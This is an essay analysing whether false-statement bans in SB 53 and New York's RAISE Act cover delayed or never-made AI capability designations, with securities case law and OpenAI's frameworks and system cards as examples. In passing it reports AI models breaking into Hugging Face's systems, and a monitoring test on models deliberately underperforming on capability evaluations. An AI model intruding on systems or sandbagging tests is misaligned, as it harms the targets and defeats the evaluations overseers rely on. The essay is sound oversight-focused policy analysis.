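# Anti-misrepresentation duties in frontier AI transparency laws, and capability designations that are delayed or never made

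## What a capability designation is, and what the new laws say about false statements

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they will find and manage the models' most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A framework defines levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches each one. A capability designation is a developer's formal decision that a model has reached a threshold. Once the developer makes this designation, the framework requires the safeguards for that threshold.

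Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it leaves the designation to the developer, which writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and chooses when to decide. Deciding that a model is dangerous brings the developer delay and expense. It is unclear whether a law against false statements applies to a developer that does not decide.

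### From test score to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity capability, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many hardened systems without human involvement, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

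A model designated High in cybersecurity needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model designated Critical needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would satisfy the Critical standard.

The designation process starts with automated tests of every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for further research, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive". Its findings are recommendations that OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects,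 with oversight from a committee of the board. A score above the indicative threshold does not by itself decide the determination, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53, though, is a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The highest of its three cyber tiers repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word and also relies on holistic judgment. Its mitigations section has a more general rule than the halt on development: OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a particular commitment in court therefore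 first has to establish which document contains it.

The current example of a designation is Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, which was still in development. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model rather than train it), and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Not all of the disruption came from the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also stopped some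 training for two weeks because other models it had developed had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold and called it "the first model we are designating at this level". OpenAI released the model two days later.

The designation came 25 days after the first warning, and OpenAI began adding safeguards at the start of that period. Under its framework, work on safeguards begins once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Astra is hard to present as a case of harmful delay, but it gives a sense of how burdensome a designation is, and so of why a developer in a tighter race, or with less cash, might put one off.

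### Declarations and assertions

In lectures at Harvard in 1955, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an act rather than describe anything. A person who says "I resign" resigns by saying it. Austin called such utterances performative and held that they can be performed well or badly but are neither true nor false. For example, "I sentence you to five years" fails if the speaker is not a judge.

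John Searle, who reworked speech act theory in the 1970s, sorted speech acts by how their words come to match the world. An assertion is false if it doesn't match the world as it already is. A declaration changes the world to match its words, as when the chair closes a meeting by declaring it closed.

A capability designation is a declaration in this sense. Once it is made, the developer may no longer release the model under its ordinary safeguards. The model's capabilities stay the same, but its status under the company's rules changes, and only because people with the authority to change it have done so. Neither philosopher had corporate safety policies in mind, so applying the idea to them is an inference from how the frameworks use designations.

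Searle noticed that some declarations also make a claim of fact. An umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that the ball arrived first, and is also settling the matter for the game. The call stands even if the claim is mistaken. Designations seem to work in much the same way. A "High" designation rests on a claim about what the model can do, and the safeguards are required even if that claim is wrong.

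Some real designations are worded as findings and others as precautions. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the transparency report for the model, the company wrote that it "determined that Astra reaches the Critical level" in cybersecurity, which reads as a finding. The same passage puts Astra at High in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section OpenAI is only "treating" the model as High, as a precaution. A company that treats a model as High accepts the safeguards while claiming rather little about what the model can do. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. On the fourth, which has the model repair faulty laboratory protocols, it scored about 41% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might yet change the conclusion.

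A law against false statements is hard to apply to a designation that a developer never made, because there is no statement to compare with the facts. The lack of a designation even makes some other statements true, such as "We have not designated this model High", which stays accurate until the developer makes that designation, whatever the model can do. A court has something to check only when the developer has made a claim about the model's ability, the test results, the progress of the assessment or the developer's own compliance.

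### How a designation goes missing

A designation can fail to appear in at least four ways, and none of them requires anyone to tell a lie:

- The developer designates late, after it has already put the model to use or released it.
- The developer never runs the test that would reveal the capability.
- The developer runs the test and leaves the result "under assessment".
- The developer rewrites the threshold, so that the model no longer reaches it.

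Leaving a result open is often right, because test scores are noisy and a model may do well only because the questions were in its training data. OpenAI worried about such contamination, so it built a second version of one exploit-writing benchmark for Astra from newer vulnerabilities. But the Preparedness Framework sets no time limit on deep dives, and until the research ends, the advisory group has not found either that the model crossed the threshold or that it did not. OpenAI writes in its newer framework that it has taken a more cautious approach, treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It describes having done this in some cases but does not commit to doing it by a certain date.

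Deciding whether to test at all also takes some judgment. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. The criteria for internal systems and updates are looser, such as a "substantial increase" in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves doubtful cases.

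Frameworks also change, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories with High and Critical thresholds to a group that the company only studies further. One reason OpenAI gave was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later designated Astra under the existing definition of Critical, so in that case it did not remove the threshold before the model could reach it. SB 53 permits such changes, but a large developer that makes a material modification must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

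### The statement ban in SB 53

SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, a more demanding bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two bills, lists the audits among the provisions that the legislature left out of SB 53. Between the two bills, the governor convened an expert group, which argued for a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Under this approach, companies would publish information about their systems, and others could check their safety claims independently. Without compulsory audits, SB 53 relies for much of this checking on whistleblowers, whom it protects, and on the threat of liability for untrue statements.

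The law also creates the occasions for those statements. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, in which a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. For a large developer the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part that outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under its framework. (The Future of Privacy Forum's account extends these risk summaries to all frontier developers; the statute confines them to large ones.)

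To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, so a model that only the developer's own staff use triggers no public report. Large developers instead send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. They send these confidentially, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Section 22757.12(e) contains the statement ban. It consists of two prohibitions and an exception.

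The first prohibition applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that the developer's frontier models pose or how the developer manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It covers statements about implementing or complying with the developer's own framework. Neither prohibition is limited to the documents the law requires, so on their face both extend to blog posts and interviews.

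The subjects are narrower than they may look. Catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
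- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

If a model helps a human gang break into banks and the gang directs each step, that help does not obviously fit the part about cyberattacks. But it could be enough for a High designation in a developer's framework. A false statement about it might therefore fall outside the prohibition on false statements about catastrophic risk and still breach the one on framework compliance. This is one reading of the text, and the interpretation is not settled.

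The act does not define "materially", which most naturally applies to "misleading" as well as "false". In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. But SB 53 does not protect investors in particular, and a member of the public, a state official and a business customer might each find different things important. This uncertainty may matter little for designations. If a framework makes the conditions of release depend on a threshold, it is hard to argue that information about crossing it is immaterial.

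The ban covers "false or misleading" statements, so a developer can break it with a statement that is accurate but misleading. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. They call silence a pure omission if it makes no other statement misleading. The ban does not mention omissions.

The prohibitions also do not require that the developer knew its statement was wrong. The developer's state of mind matters under the good-faith exception, which exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If an executive sincerely tells reporters that no test raised concerns, without having looked at the results, the statement may have been made in good faith but was probably not reasonable. A statement that is literally defensible but was chosen to mislead fails the good-faith condition. The subdivision does not specify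 who must prove good faith or reasonableness.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and misstates its catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act. The clause also covers a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework, which is a separate violation from misdescribing that compliance.

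New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, was rewritten in March 2026, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also imposes legal duties on frontier developers concerning what they say about their risks and frameworks. The version the legislature first passed mentioned omissions as well as statements.

Providers of general-purpose AI models can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025) and accept duties to notify the EU's AI Office.

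### An invented example

An example makes it easier to compare the competing views of what these rules can do about silence. Suppose a large frontier developer's framework designates a model "High" if it scores 60% on a certain cyber test, and a High model needs extra safeguards before release. The test measures attacks that the model carries out without human supervision, so the risk stays within SB 53's definition.

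| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The model scores 64%. The developer orders a re-test and sets no date for it. |
| 20 March | The model is in wide use inside the company. |
| 10 April | The developer releases the model without the High safeguards. Its transparency report describes the assessment of cyber capability as one that "is continuing" and does not give the score. |
| 1 July | The developer designates the model High. |

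In one respect, a real case would probably be harder for the Attorney General than this hypothetical. Here a score of 60% means High, whereas at OpenAI a score above the indicative threshold only starts a discussion in which the committee can weigh the quality of the test and ask for more evidence. A developer with a framework like OpenAI's could reply that a score of 64% never established that the model had reached High.

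In other respects they are awkward. The developer publishes nothing about the model for the first forty days, and it need not publish a transparency report, because use by its own staff is not deployment. Its public statement on 10 April is arguably accurate, because the developer has ordered a re-test and has not yet run it. The developer also releases the model without safeguards, but that is conduct rather than a statement.

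The only change in Variant B is that the developer never runs the test. Internal use and release happen on the same dates, with the same transparency report, but there is no score to leave out and no designation in July.

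## The view that a ban on false statements does not reach silence

On the simplest reading of these laws, the ban on false statements does not cover a missing designation, because a developer that says nothing makes no statement. This argument rests on the text of the statutes and on case law from another field, and nobody seems to have published it in this form about capability designations. The nearest published discussion is a comment thread under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, where readers debated whether the ban encourages developers to say less about catastrophic risk.

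### What a developer has to do to break the ban

SB 53's ban covers statements and does not mention omissions. The good-faith exception also applies to "a statement", as does the part of the penalty clause that enforces the ban.

The rest of the act supports a narrow reading of the ban, because it contains several duties to speak. In AGORA's copy of the act, the penalty clause lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report a critical safety incident, failing to comply with one's own framework, and making a prohibited statement. If the ban already covered silence, California would have had less need for separate penalties for not publishing and not reporting.

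None of these duties requires a developer to announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days comes closest, but a high test score does not count as one. The term covers only three things: deaths or injuries from tampering with a model, theft of it or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased risk.

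The legislature also narrowed the ban late in the bill's passage. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exception among the amendments and describes it as limiting the prohibition. This shows that legislators wanted a milder ban than the original, but it is not evidence of what they thought about omissions.

### The word that New York dropped

New York's legislature did write a ban that mentioned omissions. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Under section 1421(5), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the section required.

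The March 2026 rewrite, bill A9449, repealed and replaced the whole article. In the new text, given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the ban on false statements in section 1421(4) matches California's almost word for word. New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists A9449 as signed into law as chapter 96 of 2026. New York adds a letter to a bill's number when legislators amend it, and this number has none, so the wording introduced in January appears to be final.

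| | Signed in December 2025 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Large developers, defined by spending on training compute | All frontier developers for statements about risk; large frontier developers for statements about their frameworks |
| What | False or materially misleading statements or omissions | Materially false or misleading statements |
| Where | In or regarding documents that the section required | Anywhere, if the statement is about catastrophic risk, its management or framework compliance |
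| State of mind | The developer must act knowingly | No requirement of knowledge |
| Exception | None | Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances |

The new text is in some ways stricter for developers that make statements, because the state no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was wrong. A developer can now break the law with a careless blog post. But the new text is more lenient toward silence, since leaving something out is no longer a violation in its own right.

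But the December act banned omissions only from a safety and security protocol, a record of the tests and results used to assess the model, and reports of safety incidents. The act did not require a transparency report. A developer that knowingly left a bad score out of its test record would have broken the law, but one that recorded the score accurately and never drew a conclusion from it would probably have omitted nothing, because the act did not require it to designate models.

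The old act was stricter about timing. It counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer therefore had to meet the act's requirements, including the one on test records, before using a model widely in-house. Under the rewritten act, as in California, only making the model available to a third party counts as deployment.

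### How much the deletion proves

When a legislature deletes a word, courts sometimes infer that it also meant to remove what the word covered. That inference is weaker here because the drafters replaced a whole statute rather than striking one word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor opened negotiations with a proposal that matched SB 53 almost word for word. "Omissions" disappeared along with most of the surrounding text, including a duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

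The December text was also provisional from the start. Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), tied her signature to an agreement with legislators on the changes. When the rewrite became law, the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gave a long list of notable differences, which included details as small as the exemption for universities but not the change to the statement ban. Lawyers who advise developers apparently did not see the removal of "omissions" as a major concession.

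On the other hand, the legislators bargained over single words. According to Route Fifty, they changed the duty to explain how a developer will "approach" risks to how it will "handle" them, and had the word "detail" added. They also restored a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which can start from a reasonable belief that one has occurred. They could have asked for the word "omissions" too, but it is unclear whether they asked and were refused or never thought of it.

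Illinois then adopted the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements with a good-faith exception, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording, which does not mention omissions. A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, would have made it a violation "to omit a material fact", but only from a certification that the developer had made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Drafters who want to cover omissions therefore have a familiar phrase they can use. But other states may have copied California's wording only because it was convenient.

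The deletion is modest evidence about New York's act and almost none about California's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 six months before Hochul signed the rewrite, so New York's later choices cannot show what California's legislators meant.

### *Macquarie v. Moab*

American courts have much more experience with silence in securities law. The closest federal precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a regulation capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the regulation in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil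 was in decline. Its share price fell about 41%, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

The case concerned how two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules relate. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and also the omission of material facts necessary to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. Moab argued that Item 303 required Macquarie to disclose, and that its silence was therefore fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). A federal appeals court accepted that a breach of Item 303 could support this claim on its own.

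The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion defines a pure omission as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence". A child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has committed a pure omission, but if he tells them only that he had dessert, he has told a half-truth. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths and lies, because a court must identify a statement before it can ask what further facts the statement needed.

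This reasoning seems to apply more strongly to SB 53. The Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) did not reach pure omissions even though the rule contains the verb "omit". The bans in California and New York mention only statements.

The Court also rejected the argument by Moab and the federal government that, because reasonable investors know what Item 303 requires, a report that lists no bad trend implies that the company knows of none. It answered that this would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and shift its focus from fraud to disclosure. A state attorney general could similarly argue that readers of an AI transparency report know the law requires a summary of test results, so a report without an alarming result implies that there was none. In response, a California court could add to the Court's reasoning that SB 53 already penalises a developer for publishing a report that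 lacks required contents, so the court need not treat every gap as a misleading statement.

The comparison with *Macquarie* is limited because the Court was interpreting an anti-fraud rule and worried about turning it into a general duty of disclosure. That worry has less force for SB 53, which is a transparency law. *Macquarie* also concerned lawsuits by private investors. The Court stressed that the SEC could still enforce Item 303, much as California's Attorney General can sue over a deficient transparency report, though neither power helps if no rule required the missing fact.

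### When the developer sells shares

The Court argued partly by contrasting Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 applies to registration statements, which companies file before they sell shares to the public. It creates liability for untrue statements, half-truths, and omissions of a material fact "required to be stated therein". The quoted phrase covers pure omissions, so Congress had shown that it could write such a rule, but neither Congress nor the SEC used similar language for Rule 10b-5(b).

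This contrast now matters in practice for AI developers. Anthropic filed a registration statement on 26 October 2026, and nearly a third of its 335 pages is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of the warnings concern designations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities that should be restricted. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another, that AI progress could outrun Anthropic's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

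Suppose the developer in the invented example also sells shares, and its registration statement takes effect on 1 April. By then the company has the 64% score but has not designated the model or told anyone outside the company. Under the statement ban, that silence is a pure omission. Under Section 11, a shareholder could argue that the securities rules required the company to disclose the score, because a High designation might delay the release or raise its costs and so reduce revenue. The shareholder would not need to identify a sentence in the filing that the silence made misleading.

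The developer would probably reply that one test result on one model is not material to investors, or that a score under re-test is not yet a known trend or uncertainty. No court seems to have decided such a case. Even if the shareholder won, Section 11 would be a limited remedy for a missing designation. It protects people who buy shares, whereas SB 53 excludes falls in share value from the property damage that can make a risk catastrophic. Section 11 would not apply to a developer that never offers shares to the public. It also covers the registration statement only as it stood when it took effect, so a score that arrived a month later would fall outside it.

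### The invented example and variant B

The developer's public silence from 1 March to 10 April is a pure omission, so the ban on false statements does not apply. The developer must still give the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But on a three-month schedule, the first summary required to cover the March test might not be due until after the release.

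Someone who holds this view would say that the 10 April transparency report accurately describes the assessment as continuing, and that the missing score is at most a gap in a document that has to summarise results. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for that gap under a different part of the act, and the developer would answer that an unfinished assessment has no result to summarise. The view is weaker here than it was in March, because the developer has now mentioned the assessment, and leaving out the score is closer to telling a half-truth than to staying silent.

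On 1 July the developer designates the model High. That announcement is true, and the four-month delay before it is not a statement.

In variant B, the developer never runs the test. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires developers to perform specific tests, although a developer's own framework may. The sentence about a continuing assessment is riskier here. It may be accurate if staff are assessing the model's cyber capability in some other way, but if nobody is assessing it, the sentence is false and the ban applies.

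A careful developer would therefore leave that sentence out. It would have said nothing false about cyber capability and would have no test result to hide. Even New York's December wording would not have helped much, because a developer cannot knowingly omit a result it does not have. Variant B without that sentence is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a ban on false statements is enough.

### What *Macquarie* left open

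The best reply is that few developers stay completely silent for long. *Macquarie* left liability for half-truths intact, and in a footnote the Court declined to say what counts as a statement or when a half-truth is misleading. Ronald Mann, in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* (2024), doubted that the decision would matter much in practice, because Moab might be able to rewrite its complaint. It could allege that Macquarie's periodic filings were misleading because they omitted the sulphur regulation, instead of objecting to the company's silence.

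California's Attorney General could do the same with a transparency report. A large developer has to publish one with each new frontier model, so after release a court will usually have some statement to compare with the facts. A developer could realistically stay completely silent mainly about a model it keeps inside the company.

State courts also need not follow *Macquarie*, which interprets a federal rule. California's courts have the final word on California's statutes, and SB 53 directs them to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include more transparency. A judge could rely on that instruction to find a statement misleading because of what it left out. Finding a violation where the developer made no statement would be a much bigger step, because it would ignore the word "statement," which defines the ban.

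The view also concerns only the ban on false statements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other laws in place. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company misled the public, relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In New York, the new office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting requirements. If the office required developers to report when a model reaches a capability threshold, a developer that said nothing would violate that requirement, and the state would not need to show that it had made a misleading statement.

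## The view that a missing designation makes other statements misleading

A developer can break the ban on misleading statements only by making a statement, but releasing a model requires it to make several. Any of them can mislead if the developer leaves out a bad test score or the fact that it has put off a decision. On this view, the ban indirectly covers many missing designations. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It draws on the text of SB 53 and on two lines of cases, one about opinions in securities filings and one about omissions in California consumer law.

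The argument runs as follows:

1. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.
2. In its framework, the developer has already told the public that a model at a certain threshold gets certain safeguards.
3. Readers who see the model released without those safeguards will conclude that the developer assessed it and found it below the threshold.
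4. If the developer knows facts that contradict this conclusion and leaves them out, its report is a half-truth. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

This view's weakest point is the conclusion it says readers draw from the missing safeguards. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a filing that mentioned no bad trend as an assurance that there was none. The inference there depended on investors knowing what the SEC requires, whereas here it depends on a promise the developer itself published. That difference is real, but a court would still be more comfortable with a specific sentence it could call misleading, so the outcome depends heavily on what developers write.

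### The duty to speak at release

SB 53 lists the "results" of risk assessments separately from the assessments themselves. The text that AGORA reproduces requires only "summaries" of both, so a developer can probably leave out an exact score. A report that describes a test but gives no idea how the model did is harder to defend.

A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that redacts a score therefore usually leaves a visible sign of the redaction and an original that the Attorney General can ask for. This rule doesn't protect a developer that omits the score without saying so.

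Leaving out required contents makes the report non-compliant, which carries its own penalty, and may also make the rest of the report misleading. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, so a developer that honestly thought it could omit a result might escape liability for the misleading statement and still owe a penalty for the incomplete report.

The reporting duty, however, arises only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. SB 53 does not require a new report if staff discover a week after release that the model is more dangerous than they thought.

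### *Omnicare* and the three ways an opinion can mislead

Much of what developers write about thresholds is judgment, which can turn out wrong without being a lie. The leading U.S. case on this problem is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. Before selling shares, it wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, and an appeals court let them proceed on the basis that Omnicare's opinion was objectively wrong.

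The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion uses the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has just released a sharper one, her statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says only that she believes her televisions are the sharpest, the statement stays true, because she does believe it. But the Court described three ways in which a company can still be liable for an opinion:

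- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- The speaker supports it with a fact that is untrue, such as a patented technology that the company does not use.
- The speaker leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the opinion. A company that calls its conduct lawful without having asked a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead people even if it is sincere.

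A developer's statement in a transparency report that "our experts judged that the model does not reach High" is false if the experts concluded the opposite or had not reached a conclusion. The wording matters because people within a company may disagree. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. If the advisers found that a model had reached High and the leadership overruled them, "we judged" could be honest, but "our experts judged" would be false. The group's written recommendation would show what the advisers concluded.

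The sentence also contains ordinary factual claims that experts examined this model and reached a view. It is false if they examined only an earlier version. A fuller explanation gives a court more to check. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that earlier models had fallen short on at least one of its cyber tests, and that the Safety Advisory Group and company leadership had reviewed the results before deciding that those models were not High. The test records and the group's papers could confirm or refute each part of that explanation.

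Omitted facts best support a complaint about a missing designation. The experts may never have run the cyber test that the framework describes, or they may have seen a score above the threshold and decided to wait. A reader would expect to be told either fact.

The Court limited this kind of claim. A company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. It can say that it believes a practice is legal without disclosing that one junior lawyer had doubts, if six senior colleagues approved the practice. Readers must also consider hedges, surrounding text and the customs of the industry. The person suing must identify the particular facts the company left out, which the Court called "no small task for an investor". This should be easier for an attorney general, who can investigate and may hear from whistleblowers.

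*Omnicare* does not automatically apply to SB 53, because Section 11 expressly covers the omission of facts needed to keep a statement from misleading, and SB 53 has no such clause. But "misleading" would add very little to "false" in SB 53 if it did not cover accurate statements that deceive by leaving something out. The U.S. Supreme Court also found this principle in the common law of misrepresentation, especially where the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as a developer often does about its model's scores.

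Section 11 also makes companies strictly liable, while SB 53 has an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exception seems to fit the Court's distinctions fairly well. An opinion the speaker does not hold is not in good faith, and an opinion given without the expected inquiry is probably not reasonable. A careful judgment that later proves wrong still meets both conditions.

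### "Does not reach"

OpenAI assessed two models for AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. According to the passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold".

Whether these words are a statement of fact or of opinion depends on the framework. OpenAI decides by holistic judgment, so a court would probably treat them as an opinion. In the invented example, where 60% on one test means High, the same words would be a statement of fact, and a score of 64% would make them false.

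At a company like OpenAI, the Attorney General would need evidence from inside, such as a recommendation that contradicted the company's decision, test results that staff omitted from the advisory group's report, or messages showing that the company had postponed the decision until after the launch. Disagreement from outside would not be enough. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical designation in biology but was not confident that they didn't. If an informed reader can be that unsure, a developer can reasonably decide either way.

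OpenAI had made the same claim about the original GPT-6 Astra in September, writing that the model "does not reach our High threshold" in self-improvement. Part of its evidence was a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, on which Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. But OpenAI also warned in the same system card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model might do. It tested whether monitors would notice if Astra deliberately did badly on capability tests, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch this if the model tried to hide it.

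Such warnings make the claim harder to attack as misleading, since readers know how far to trust the tests. A developer that found the same weakness in its tests but published only "does not reach" would be easier to accuse of misleading readers, because it would be hiding the main reason to doubt its conclusion.

The good-faith exception would protect an honest judgment based on the evidence available at the time. Correcting mistakes quickly should help a developer show that it acted in good faith. OpenAI, for example, revised some health benchmark results in the Astra card 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. The exception would do little to protect a developer that published "does not reach" before anyone had looked at the scores.

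### "Treated as"

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology and chemistry follows earlier examples. In 2025, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as High in the same category without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

Developers make two claims when they write this. The first is that the safeguards for the level are in place, which deployment records and tests of the safeguards would confirm or refute. The second is that the company has not established that the model reached the level, which would be false if the advisory group had already found that it did.

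The second kind of falsehood might be hard to prove material, because the safeguards are the same either way. It would matter more if a developer said a model was "treated as High" when its own staff thought it was Critical. OpenAI protected itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex card by explaining its evidence. The model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests, but OpenAI said that even excellent results on all three would not prove that a model was High. Readers could weigh that evidence and judge whether "precaution" was a fair description.

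A developer's wording can also change. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI said it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. A month later, it said the same model had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". OpenAI may have seen no difference between the two, or it may only have been ruling out Critical. But in a lawsuit over when OpenAI had reached a finding, each side could cite one of these statements as evidence.

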